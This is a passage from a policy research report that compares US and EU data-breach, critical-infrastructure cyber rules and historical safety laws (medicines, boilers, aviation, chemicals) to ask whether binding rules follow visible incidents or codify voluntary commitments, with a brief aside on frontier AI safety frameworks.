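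The third rule protects investors. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, told listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Most companies had to comply from 18 December 2023. The SEC had issued guidance in 2011 and 2018 but considered the resulting disclosures too inconsistent.

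None of the three rules anticipated the problem, since breaches of personal data at companies and agencies had been public knowledge for years before each was adopted. The right verdict is "unclear". The rules do show that officials can add notification duties through a stimulus package, a general reform or an agency's ordinary rulemaking without waiting for a particular scandal, but years of earlier breaches had probably already persuaded those officials that the problem was real.

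No single scandal explains the recent changes, either. In October 2025 California enacted SB 446, which replaced the vague timing of the 2002 law with a deadline of 30 days from discovery, effective 1 January 2026. For breaches that affect more than 500 Californians, the company must also send the state attorney general a copy of the notice within another 15 days. Mutual funds had protested in 2002, but an analysis by the California Legislature recorded no opposition to SB 446, perhaps because companies had by then been sending such notices for two decades. LegiScan's *CA SB446* shows an Assembly vote of 74 to 0.

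Elsewhere, there has been pressure to loosen the rules. In May 2025 banking associations petitioned the SEC to withdraw its four-day disclosure rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to breaches likely to create a high risk for people.

### Few promises to turn into law

Companies had promised so little about breach notification that its history is better evidence of how legislators react to incidents than of how voluntary commitments become law. Skinner writes that merchants rarely told customers about breaches voluntarily and instead waited for customers to complain. Comments prepared for an Assembly hearing in June 2002 described card issuers and telephone companies that absorbed fraud losses as "customer service" without telling customers that someone had misused their accounts.

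SB 1386 turned voluntary practice into law to a small extent. It let a company meet its legal duty by following its own notification procedures instead of the methods in the law, provided they were just as prompt. But the legislature created that duty against the wishes of much of the industry, and it had no widely adopted code to copy. By contrast, legislators can require a frontier AI company that has published a safety framework to do what it says it already does. A similar law for AI might therefore need less pressure to pass than SB 1386 did.

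| Field | California | Other 49 states | General federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Few; some companies had their own notification procedures | Few | Few |
| Ready proposal | Probably Simitian's plan; its date is uncertain | California's law of 2002 | Bills from 2005 onwards |
| Incident | Teale break-in, 5 April 2002, public by 24 May; close match | ChoicePoint, February 2005, then many others; close match | ChoicePoint, TJX, Target, Equifax; close match |
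| Law | Signed 25 September 2002; duty to notify residents; lawsuits and court orders | Passed 2005–2018; similar duties, with penalties that vary by state | None |
| Entry into force | 1 July 2003 | From 2005, varying by state | None |
| Verdict | Reactive: the sponsor rewrote his bill after the break-in | Reactive as a group: 43 states acted within 52 months of ChoicePoint; unclear for the last six | No law despite repeated incidents; disputes over preemption and committee authority |

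## Cyber rules for power grids, pipelines and water

American electricity companies followed written reliability rules for decades before any law required it, and pipeline companies had voluntary security guidelines from a federal agency. These industries are a better test of how promises become law than data breaches are, because companies had promised very little about breaches. The power grid now has binding cyber standards, and pipelines are under temporary orders that the government keeps renewing. Water utilities still have no federal minimum standard for cyber security, although hackers attacked water systems in about a dozen states in the summer of 2026.

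### Voluntary rules for the grid

On 9 November 1965 a blackout left 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario without power. A 1967 bill in Congress proposed a council to coordinate the power companies. The bill failed, but in June 1968 the industry set up its own council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). According to NERC's *Milestones*, the bill prompted this move, which fits the theory of Maxwell and colleagues that industries regulate themselves when a law seems likely. After another blackout, in New York City in 1977, Congress let the government propose voluntary reliability standards, but the government never did.

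In 1992 NERC's board declared that compliance with its rules should be mandatory, but NERC had no power to enforce them. After two large blackouts in the western United States in 1996, some utilities there signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain standards. In 1997 a Department of Energy task force and a panel formed by NERC both concluded that the rules had to be mandatory and that this would require a federal law. Their main concern was growing competition in the electricity market. A company that competes on price has a reason to spend less on a grid it shares with its rivals.

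Both panels recommended an independent, self-regulatory body to write and enforce standards across North America, which is close to what Congress eventually created. The Senate passed a reliability bill in June 2000, but the House did not. Ontario made NERC's standards mandatory before Congress acted, on 1 May 2002, the day it opened its electricity market to competition. NERC's chronology lists no major blackout in the five years before that date, so Ontario is evidence against the claim that voluntary standards become law only after visible incidents. The counterexample is imperfect because the province had lost power in the 1965 blackout.

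### From the 2003 blackout to binding standards

The worst blackout in North American history cut power to 50 million people on 14 August 2003. Power lines in Ohio had sagged into trees, and a software fault had disabled the control room's alarms. In April 2004, a US-Canadian task force called mandatory standards the most important measure for preventing future blackouts.

Congress still took almost two years after the blackout to act. In November 2003 a Senate filibuster stopped a large energy bill that contained the reliability provisions, mainly because of disputes about its other parts. The provisions became law on 8 August 2005 as part of the Energy Policy Act, which allowed a self-regulatory organisation to enforce standards under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

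While Congress debated, NERC had rewritten its old guides as 90 measurable standards and expected companies to follow them voluntarily from April 2005. After the law passed, it submitted these and 12 more to FERC, which approved 83 of the 102 in March 2007. From 18 June 2007, a violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day. This is an unusually clear case of voluntary standards becoming binding, because the regulator attached fines to standards that the industry had written for itself.

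| Interval | Dates | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Panels' recommendation to law | 1997 to 8 August 2005 | About 8 years |
| Blackout to law | 14 August 2003 to 8 August 2005 | Just under 24 months |
| Law to enforceable reliability standards | 8 August 2005 to 18 June 2007 | 22 months |
| Law to FERC's order on cyber security | 8 August 2005 to 18 January 2008 | 29 months |
| Blackout to FERC's order on cyber security | 14 August 2003 to 18 January 2008 | 53 months |

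Zhang's *Cybersecurity Policy for the Electricity Sector* calls the blackout the biggest factor in making the standards mandatory. The dates support this. The proposal had failed to become law for six years, then passed within two years of the blackout, after the official investigators had asked for it. But Congress also wanted the energy bill for many other reasons, so the blackout may have had less influence on exactly when the provisions passed.

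### Cyber rules without a cyberattack

According to FERC, the 2005 law also gave it the power to approve mandatory cyber standards for the grid. NERC had adopted cyber standards in 2003. On 18 January 2008, FERC issued Order No. 706, which made a set of cyber standards binding and told NERC to make significant changes to them.

No cyberattack caused the 2003 blackout. Lindberg (2022), in an overview of cyber rules for energy companies, describes the May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline as the first cyberattack with a significant public impact in the United States. If that is right, electricity companies had binding cyber rules 13 years before any cyberattack had such an impact there.

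The reliability standards are therefore reactive and the cyber standards anticipatory, although both rest on the same law. Congress probably would not have given FERC this authority without the blackout. The necessity claim can be defended on that ground, but it becomes much weaker, because the incident no longer has to resemble the danger that the rule addresses. One accident can lead a legislature to put an agency in charge of a whole field, and the agency can then write rules about dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet.

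These cyber rules have had problems. Zhang writes that they were aimed at daily operations rather than rare, severe attacks, and that a House committee found companies were avoiding compliance. For *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, Sahin, Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had implemented, audited or helped write the standards, which now number 14. They found that the industry's slow, consensus-based process produces outdated requirements, and that audits can be subjective and inconsistent. Earlier studies they review still credit the standards with giving utilities a baseline level of security.

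### Pipelines before the Colonial attack

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. Its parent department, Homeland Security, has had the authority to impose cyber rules on pipelines since it was created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but TSA published voluntary guidelines instead. Jack Fox, who managed its pipeline security until 2016, defended this choice in Bloomberg News' *Pipelines balked when 'blinking red' hack alert went off in 2012* (2021). He said that many companies did more than regulation would have required, and that they would respond to a phone call from TSA the next day, whereas changing a regulation took months or years.

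In 2012 Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed cyber security requirements for critical infrastructure, including energy and water systems, with fines for companies that didn't meet them. Within weeks of the bill's introduction, Homeland Security warned that hackers had spent months trying to get into the computers of gas pipeline operators. Every major US oil company lobbied on the bill, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a powerful business lobby, opposed it. Lieberman and Senator Susan Collins then dropped the mandates and fines, but the Chamber still opposed the bill. In November it fell nine votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a Republican-led filibuster.

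US intelligence officials warned in 2019 that a cyberattack could disrupt a pipeline "for days to weeks". TSA still issued no binding rules, and in April 2021 it was updating its voluntary guidelines. For nine years, serious public warnings without actual harm did not change the law.

### Twenty days after Colonial

Around 7 May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The company's 5,500-mile system supplied about 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast. Colonial shut it down, filling stations ran out of fuel, and the company paid a ransom of about $5 million. Service resumed after five days.

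TSA issued its first binding directive on 27 May, 20 days after the attack. Operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have a security coordinator available at all hours, and find and fix weaknesses in their defences, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025). Lindberg adds that the directive required companies to assess themselves against TSA's existing voluntary guidelines. A second directive, issued on 19 July, 73 days after the attack, required specific protective measures, including a response plan and a yearly design review by an outside party, according to a Federal Register notice.

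TSA could move this fast because Congress had already given it emergency powers. The relevant law, quoted in TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E*, lets TSA issue a directive without public comment, a cost-benefit analysis or the approval of the Secretary of Homeland Security if the head of the agency decides that transportation security requires it immediately. The directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it.

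There is strong evidence that the attack caused these rules. Homeland Security describes the directives as a response to Colonial. The agency had held the necessary authority for almost two decades without using it, and its update to the voluntary guidelines in April suggests that it had no plans to issue binding rules in May. The Biden administration, which took office that January, might have regulated pipelines eventually, but probably not that month. The industry did not ask for the change either. Even after the attack, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, called any discussion of regulation "premature".

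### An emergency rule that stayed

Pipeline operators objected to the requirements of July 2021, and The Record, a cyber security news site, reports that the backlash forced TSA to make them more flexible. TSA (2022) presented the new version, issued in July 2022, as a response to a threat that had "evolved and intensified". The revised directive sets security goals and lets each company choose how to meet them. Each company writes a plan and must carry it out once TSA approves it. This gives companies more freedom than a set standard would, but less than if they could follow their own plans without approval.

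The directives last only about a year, so TSA has to keep renewing them. It proposed a permanent rule in November 2024, but in May 2025 it replaced the second directive with another version, which Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) summarises. In January 2026, more than four and a half years after the attack, pipeline companies' cyber duties still rested on the emergency directives, according to TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026). TSA was asking for permission to collect the related paperwork for three more years, so it probably did not expect to finish the permanent rule soon. It estimated that 100 respondents would each spend about 800 hours a year on this paperwork, or about 80,000 hours in total.

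### The same duty by way of Congress

Congress also responded to Colonial with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law on 15 March 2022, ten months after the attack. It requires companies in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Until then the government had mostly relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily.

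Colonial was one of several reasons for the law. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) also cites SolarWinds, a spying campaign in which hackers entered government networks through a software supplier, and fears of Russian cyberattacks linked to the invasion of Ukraine, which began 19 days before the law's enactment. In March 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel that Congress had created, had already recommended a national law on reporting cyber incidents. Of these events, only the SolarWinds campaign had begun by then, and nobody had discovered it. The law is probably reactive, but it is harder to attribute to a single incident than the pipeline directives are.

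The duty depends on a detailed rule from CISA, which has taken far longer than the law itself. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. Many commenters wanted the rule to cover fewer companies, impose less work and match other federal reporting rules more closely. A shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security delayed the rule further. CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), it was still pending on 10 November, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA under its general reporting system.

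After the Colonial attack, TSA and Congress each moved to make companies report cyber incidents to the same agency. TSA imposed that duty on pipelines in 20 days. Congress took ten months to pass CIRCIA, its law for critical industries, and the reporting duty in it was still not binding in November 2026, five and a half years after the attack. CIRCIA covers many more companies, which explains part of the difference. A forecaster who treated CIRCIA's passage as the start of the duty would be wrong by more than four years.

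### Water: attacks without new standards

Some water utilities do have legal duties on cyber security. In 2002 Congress required systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess threats to their supply. A 2018 law requires these assessments to cover computer systems, and utilities must review them every five years. But the utilities certify their own work, and the law sets no minimum level of security. About 81 percent of the country's 49,500 community water systems are too small to be covered, though they serve only 7 percent of the people who use such systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026).

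Even this light duty has been hard to enforce. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water, reported in 2024 that more than 70 percent of the water systems it inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements. That same year, its inspector general examined 1,062 large systems and found serious cyber weaknesses in 97 of them, which served 26.6 million people.

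In March 2023 the EPA tried to strengthen the rules without a new law. States already inspect water systems every three years, and the agency issued a memorandum telling them to check the cyber security of control equipment during those inspections. Opponents sued, arguing that the EPA had skipped the legal procedure for making rules and that the drinking water law gave it no such power. The agency withdrew the memorandum that October. Willson (2026), in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, attributes the defeat to Republican-led states and industry groups.

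The following month, hackers linked to Iran took over a control device at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The attack made national news, but Congress imposed no new standards on water utilities in the next two years.

A much larger series of attacks began in July 2026. On 26 and 27 July, hackers targeted control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to Water Online (2026). In Braham, a city of fewer than 2,000 people, they shut down the controls for the treatment plant and well, and officials asked residents to save water until the system was working again hours later. In August, CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* reported suspicions that Iran-backed hackers were responsible.

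Nobody has published a full count of the attacks. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, cites an industry coalition that referred to hundreds of affected systems. Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* gives a more cautious estimate of at least several dozen systems, because some figures in circulation count utilities that reported an incident while others count devices merely exposed to the internet. Some utilities told customers to boil their water as a precaution, but by early August there were no reports of major problems with drinking water safety.

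Many of the weaknesses were simple. Utilities had connected equipment to the internet when they should not have, and some devices had default passwords or none. Basic standards could have prevented such attacks, so the attacks meet the test for matching a visible incident to a rule.

### What Congress has done about water

Two bills would create such standards. In August 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would let the EPA set standards, assess utilities and order them to fix serious weaknesses. *Summary Water Cyber Shield Act* (2026), from Schiff's office, cites official warnings about Iranian cyberattacks as a reason for urgency, but Willson describes the bill as effectively a second attempt at the EPA's 2023 approach.

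The other bill, H.R. 2594 from April 2025, would create a body led by the water industry to write standards under EPA oversight, much as NERC writes them for electricity under FERC. The main association of water utilities, AWWA, has asked Congress to consider it, so the industry might accept binding rules if it gets to write them. Neither bill had moved forward by 28 August, according to Ampyx Cyber. A House subcommittee then scheduled a hearing on drinking water bills for 3 September, according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress.

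Republican leaders have preferred helping utilities to imposing mandates. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee responsible for water, called the attacks "frightening" but said utilities needed more resources. Her committee's water bill offers grants and training. *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint* (Geller, 2026) reported that in September the White House presented a partnership with Texas as a model for protecting water systems nationally.

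It is too early to say that the 2026 attacks have failed to change the law. Congress took almost two years to act after the 2003 blackout, and the same period for water would end in July 2028. But an attack and a ready proposal have not been enough to produce a quick rule for water, where proposals for security standards go back at least to a 2009 House bill.

The politics of water also differ from those of pipelines. TSA's directives apply to about a hundred operators, most of them large companies, while federal drinking water law covers nearly 144,000 systems. Members of Congress have resisted mandates for two decades largely because they didn't want to burden the smallest utilities, whose customers would pay the cost, so the theory that a few well-organised companies block safety rules doesn't fit this case well. The attacks were also less disruptive to most Americans than the Colonial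 shutdown. Unlike power lines, water systems generally don't connect across state borders, so each failure stays local.

### Europe's two directives

The European Union gave water suppliers binding cyber duties without waiting for a disaster. Its first directive on network and information security (NIS) required operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, hospitals and drinking water, to take suitable security measures and report serious incidents. The European Commission proposed it in February 2013, the EU adopted it in July 2016, and member states had until May 2018 to put it into national law.

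No single incident explains the first directive. Negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed on the main text 16 days before the most obvious candidate, the cyberattack of 23 December 2015 that cut power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. The 2007 cyberattacks on Estonian banks and government websites alarmed European officials, but the directive passed nine years later. The Commission presented the proposal mainly as a way to raise uneven national defences to a common level.

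A second directive, NIS2, replaced it in December 2022. It covers more industries, requires a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72, and allows fines of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover for the most important companies. The Commission proposed it on 16 December 2020, after a review of the first directive found that countries applied it very differently. News of the SolarWinds campaign had broken only three days earlier, too late to have prompted such a long directive. Colonial and other ransomware attacks that followed the proposal may have made governments more willing to agree to it.

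No particular incident prompted either directive, as with the European rule on breach notification. Neither was purely anticipatory, though, because years of smaller attacks had convinced officials that the problem was real. NIS2 mostly exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover, which reduces the conflict over small utilities that has blocked American water standards.

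European legislation was also slow. The first directive took 41 months from proposal to adoption and NIS2 took 24, and each then gave member states about 22 more months to write it into national law. In November 2024 the Commission opened legal proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for missing the NIS2 deadline.

### Who already has the power to act

The speed of these responses depended mainly on whether an agency already had clear authority. The 2012 Senate bill would have covered both pipelines and water systems. After it failed, hackers attacked both. TSA had emergency powers over pipelines and used them within three weeks. The EPA had only an old drinking water law to reinterpret, and that attempt failed in court before the largest attacks. Congress took ten months to pass CIRCIA and two years to pass the grid law, and an agency then had to write or approve the detailed rules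 for each.

Authority alone is not enough to produce binding rules, since TSA had it for almost two decades and preferred voluntary guidelines. An incident mattered so much for pipelines because TSA changed its mind in response and could act by itself. In Congress, many more people have to change their minds after an incident, and opponents can wait for public attention to fade.

Emergency powers also have drawbacks. TSA had to rewrite rules it had made without public comment, and it has to keep renewing them. The grid rules took much longer, but NERC could turn standards that companies already knew into permanent requirements. When an industry has detailed voluntary standards and a regulator has clear authority, a permanent rule may not need to take as long as in either of these cases.

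### Case records

| Field | US power grid | US pipelines | US water systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | NERC's reliability guides and standards, from 1968; cyber standards, from 2003 | Practices in TSA's voluntary guidelines | Voluntary security measures beyond the required risk assessments |
| Ready proposal | Two panels' recommendations, 1997; Senate bill, 2000 | Lieberman's bill, 2012; TSA's own guidelines | House bill, 2009; H.R. 2594, April 2025 |
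| Incident | Blackout, 14 August 2003; close match for reliability, none for cyber security | Colonial, about 7 May 2021; close match | Aliquippa, November 2023; attacks in about 12 states, from July 2026; close match |
| Law | Energy Policy Act, 8 August 2005; fines of up to $1 million a day | TSA directives, 27 May and 19 July 2021; inspections and civil fines | No minimum cyber standards; EPA memorandum of March 2023 withdrawn that October |
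| Entry into force | Reliability standards, June 2007; cyber standards approved January 2008 and phased in | 28 May and 26 July 2021; still temporary in January 2026 | None |
| Verdict | Reliability standards reactive; cyber standards anticipatory, under a law that followed a blackout | Reactive: TSA abandoned its voluntary approach within 20 days | Still voluntary; too early to judge the effect of the 2026 attacks |

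| Field | CIRCIA | NIS | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Voluntary incident reports to the government | Voluntary security practices, varying by country and industry | Voluntary practices in industries outside the first directive |
| Ready proposal | Solarium Commission's recommendation, March 2020 | Commission proposal, February 2013 | Commission proposal, December 2020 |
| Incident | SolarWinds, December 2020; Colonial, May 2021; close match | Many smaller attacks; no single trigger | SolarWinds, Colonial and others; no single trigger |
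| Law | 15 March 2022; duty to report, backed by subpoenas and lawsuits | 6 July 2016; security and reporting duties, with national penalties | 14 December 2022; stricter duties and larger fines |
| Entry into force | Final rule still under review on 10 November 2026 | National laws due by May 2018 | National laws due by October 2024; most countries late |
| Verdict | Reactive, on weaker evidence than the pipeline directives | Unclear: main text agreed before the Ukrainian blackout | Unclear: proposal came from a review of the first directive |

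## Medicines, boilers, aircraft, chemicals and nuclear power after accidents

Drug testing, boiler codes, air traffic control, chemical plant rules and nuclear safety all developed after well-known accidents. People who say that disasters produce safety law usually cite industries like these, which are older than computing. In most of these cases, though, someone had drafted a proposal before the accident, and some of the laws addressed a different problem from the one in the headlines. The accidents at Bhopal and Three Mile Island also led companies to expand their voluntary controls.

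### The poisoned medicine of 1937

Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law on 12 June 1933. Congress finished work on its much-amended successor five years and one day later. Cavers, who had helped draft the original bill, writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. He thought the real fight was about how strong the law would be.

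Every member of the House had affected companies in his district. Newspapers feared losing advertising and mostly ignored the bill. In five years the *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The Senate passed a version in 1935 and the House passed one in 1936, but the bill died that June because the chambers disagreed about which agency should police advertising. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, and the House had not acted on it when people began to die.

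That September the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee shipped a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company had checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The mixture killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995). Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the FDA could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) notes that the agency would have had no case if Massengill had called the product a "solution".

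None of the earlier bills would have required the company to prove that its medicine was safe before selling it. Copeland and a House colleague proposed that requirement within months of the deaths, which Cavers considers "directly responsible" for it. It took effect when President Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938, a year before most of the other provisions. The timing claim, under which a law's content comes from older proposals, therefore fails for the Act's most important drug provision.

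It is less certain that the deaths got the rest of the bill through Congress. Ballentine writes that they hastened its passage. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann says that floundering bills finally received serious attention. But Cavers, writing a few months after the Act passed, credits the deaths only with the new clause. In his account, the last big fight, in May and June 1938, was about pesticide on apples. Growers wanted more power to go to court to challenge limits on poisonous residues, and the agriculture secretary said keeping the old law would be better than accepting their amendment. A compromise saved the bill. The dispute suggests that the deaths had not silenced the opposition, since apple growers could still put the whole bill at risk eight months later.

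### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

The drug law of 1962 began as an attempt to make medicines cheaper. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on drug prices in 1959, and a former drug company executive said there that some products didn't work. Kefauver's bill of 1961 combined price measures with more control over drug research. The industry, the American Medical Association (AMA) and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

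Meanwhile, the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey was holding up an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in many other countries. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects in newborn babies. The American cardiologist Helen Taussig told Congress about the danger in spring 1962, but only a few press reports followed. In July, Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's resistance to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page. Congress passed the law on 10 October, according to *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

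Thalidomide had been harming babies for years before most Americans heard of it. It became a visible incident in the United States because Senator Kefauver, whose bill had stalled, went to the press. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Kefauver later said the bill had been losing momentum. This is close to conclusive evidence that the scandal helped pass the law. But because Kefauver was also the one who publicized the scandal, the incident and the campaign for the law were not independent, so a simple comparison of dates is misleading.

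The new law's main requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with the harm thalidomide caused. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the 1938 law had already kept it off the American market. The new law's provisions on clinical trials, which strengthened the FDA's supervision and required patients' informed consent, were more relevant. The manufacturer had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors for what it called clinical trials, and the FDA identified 17 affected babies in the country, about ten of them linked to those trials.

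A safety scandal rescued Kefauver's bill on prices, but his price controls did not survive. *Orphans in the Market* reports that Congress also removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition.

### Boilers and the insurers

Steam boilers exploded for most of the nineteenth century before any American state had a detailed code for building them, though steamboats came under federal law earlier. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and Congress passed a steamboat inspection law that July. The Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, had already used federal money to study boiler explosions and had proposed legislation.

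The 1838 law required inspectors to check that boilers were safe without defining "safe". Local judges appointed the inspectors, so standards varied. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson while racing another steamboat, killing at least 70 people. Congress passed a much more detailed law 33 days later, requiring pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers. Work on such detailed rules had probably begun before the fire. Both laws were responses to accidents, but neither wrote into law any safety promise by the steamboat companies, which had competed on speed.

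In 1866, engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the factory boilers it insured. Factory owners who bought a policy accepted these inspections, though no law required them to. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers can act as private regulators by enforcing safety codes, paying for research and sometimes lobbying for stricter laws. Insurers can also fail at this, for example by underpricing risk to win customers. Their inspections also don't protect people who work beside uninsured boilers.

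On 20 March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Another shoe factory exploded in Lynn in 1906. In 1907 Massachusetts created a board to write binding rules for boilers, and Ohio adopted similar rules in 1911. By then manufacturers faced the prospect of a different code in every state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers began work on a common code in 1911 and published it in 1915. States then wrote it into their own laws, so manufacturers got much of the uniformity they wanted without asking Congress to override the states.

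Boilers exploded hundreds of times a year at the start of the twentieth century, so only a disaster as large as Brockton is useful evidence. The law was probably a reaction to Brockton, but it came slightly more than two years later, so the verdict under the two-year rule is "unclear".

### Aircraft before and after the Grand Canyon collision

The aviation industry wanted the first federal law on civil aviation safety. The Air Commerce Act of 20 May 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and set air traffic rules. Crashes by poorly trained pilots in worn-out military aircraft had frightened away passengers, investors and insurers, and manufacturers and would-be airlines hoped that federal licences would reassure them. Engineers had already drafted a voluntary safety code in the early 1920s, and Congress had considered aviation bills for several years.

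The best-known air disaster before the Act was the loss of the navy airship *Shenandoah* in September 1925, which killed 14 of its crew. The disaster helped put aviation policy on the agenda, but licensing civilian pilots would not have prevented it. Ordinary crashes were too common for any one to stand out, so the Act is evidence against the idea that law needs a single major disaster. But the Act wasn't anticipatory either, because everyone already knew that aeroplanes crashed.

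The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 looks like a much simpler case. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. The Act, which created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration, became law on 23 August 1958.

The Federal Aviation Act became law almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision. A government study group had warned about crowded skies in December 1955, six months before the collision, and President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser in early 1956 to plan a better system. The adviser recommended a single aviation agency in May 1957. Military jets then hit airliners in April and May 1958, killing about 60 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced the bill the day after the May collision, and it became law three months later.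 The 1958 collisions probably affected the timing of the law more than the Grand Canyon disaster did, though the earlier disaster had made the problem famous.

The 1958 Act also changed less for companies than its reputation suggests. It mainly reorganised the government, putting civil and military air traffic under one agency and transferring the power to write safety rules to it. Airlines and pilots already needed federal certificates, so although the Act was a reaction to accidents, it is weak evidence about how voluntary commitments become law.

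### Bhopal and the chemical industry's code

The gas leak at Bhopal in December 1984 led to voluntary measures before it led to law. In 1985 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started a programme to help plants and their neighbours plan for emergencies. Less than two years later, in October 1986, Congress made such planning compulsory in the same law that required annual reports of toxic emissions.

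The broader Responsible Care code came from Canada. Von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)* reports that Canadian companies drew up guiding principles first, and that Bhopal then sped up the decision to make the programme compulsory for members of their trade association. The companies acted partly because they shared a reputation. Dow's Canadian branch had found that people within six kilometres of its plants had a specific opinion of Dow, while people further away judged it by the industry as a whole. A well-run company therefore gained little public trust from its own good record.

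The CMA adopted the code in the late 1980s and test-marketed the campaign before launching it in 1990. The code had more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies graded their own progress on a six-point scale, from "no action" to "reassessing management practices". By the early 2000s, the association had expelled no members for breaking the rules.

In November 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require plants with dangerous chemicals to assess their hazards and plan for accidents. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) discusses this provision alongside Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, which likewise required managers to assess risks, write an emergency plan and train staff without prescribing particular technologies. The law fits the pattern of a voluntary practice becoming binding, though most plants did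 not have to comply until June 1999.

Congress passed the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments almost six years after Bhopal. A more recent possible trigger was the October 1989 explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, which killed 23 workers. But the accident provisions were a small part of a huge air pollution law, which also created the Acid Rain Program, and Congress might well have passed them without the explosion.

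Much of Responsible Care became legally required in other ways too. Von Knebel reports that laws and regulations required about 13 percent of the programme's content in its early years and about 75 percent by 2000. These figures show that most of a voluntary programme's content can become mandatory in about a decade, through many separate rules that attract little attention. Legislators didn't necessarily copy the code, since some of the rules might have come anyway.

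### Did the members improve?

The 1986 law required factories to report their emissions, which made it possible to check whether Responsible Care worked. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* used these reports for 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant with others of similar size that made similar products.

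Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than comparable companies. After joining, they cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they are cautious about saying that the programme made members worse. They say more firmly that they found no sign that it made members better. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could have presented a general trend as its own achievement.

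King and Lenox suggest that membership can work as a "smoke screen". A company with a poor record joins, looks like every other member and comes under less pressure to change. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start and so looked dirtier than they were.

Two later studies by the same economists examine pollution and accidents separately. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants. However, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) finds that members became less likely to have accidents. Companies may have neglected routine emissions while working to prevent explosions, which cost them money and make the news. If so, a voluntary code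 works best when failures hurt the company itself.

The association made independent certification compulsory in 2005, but *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. One reason may be that companies could choose their own auditors.

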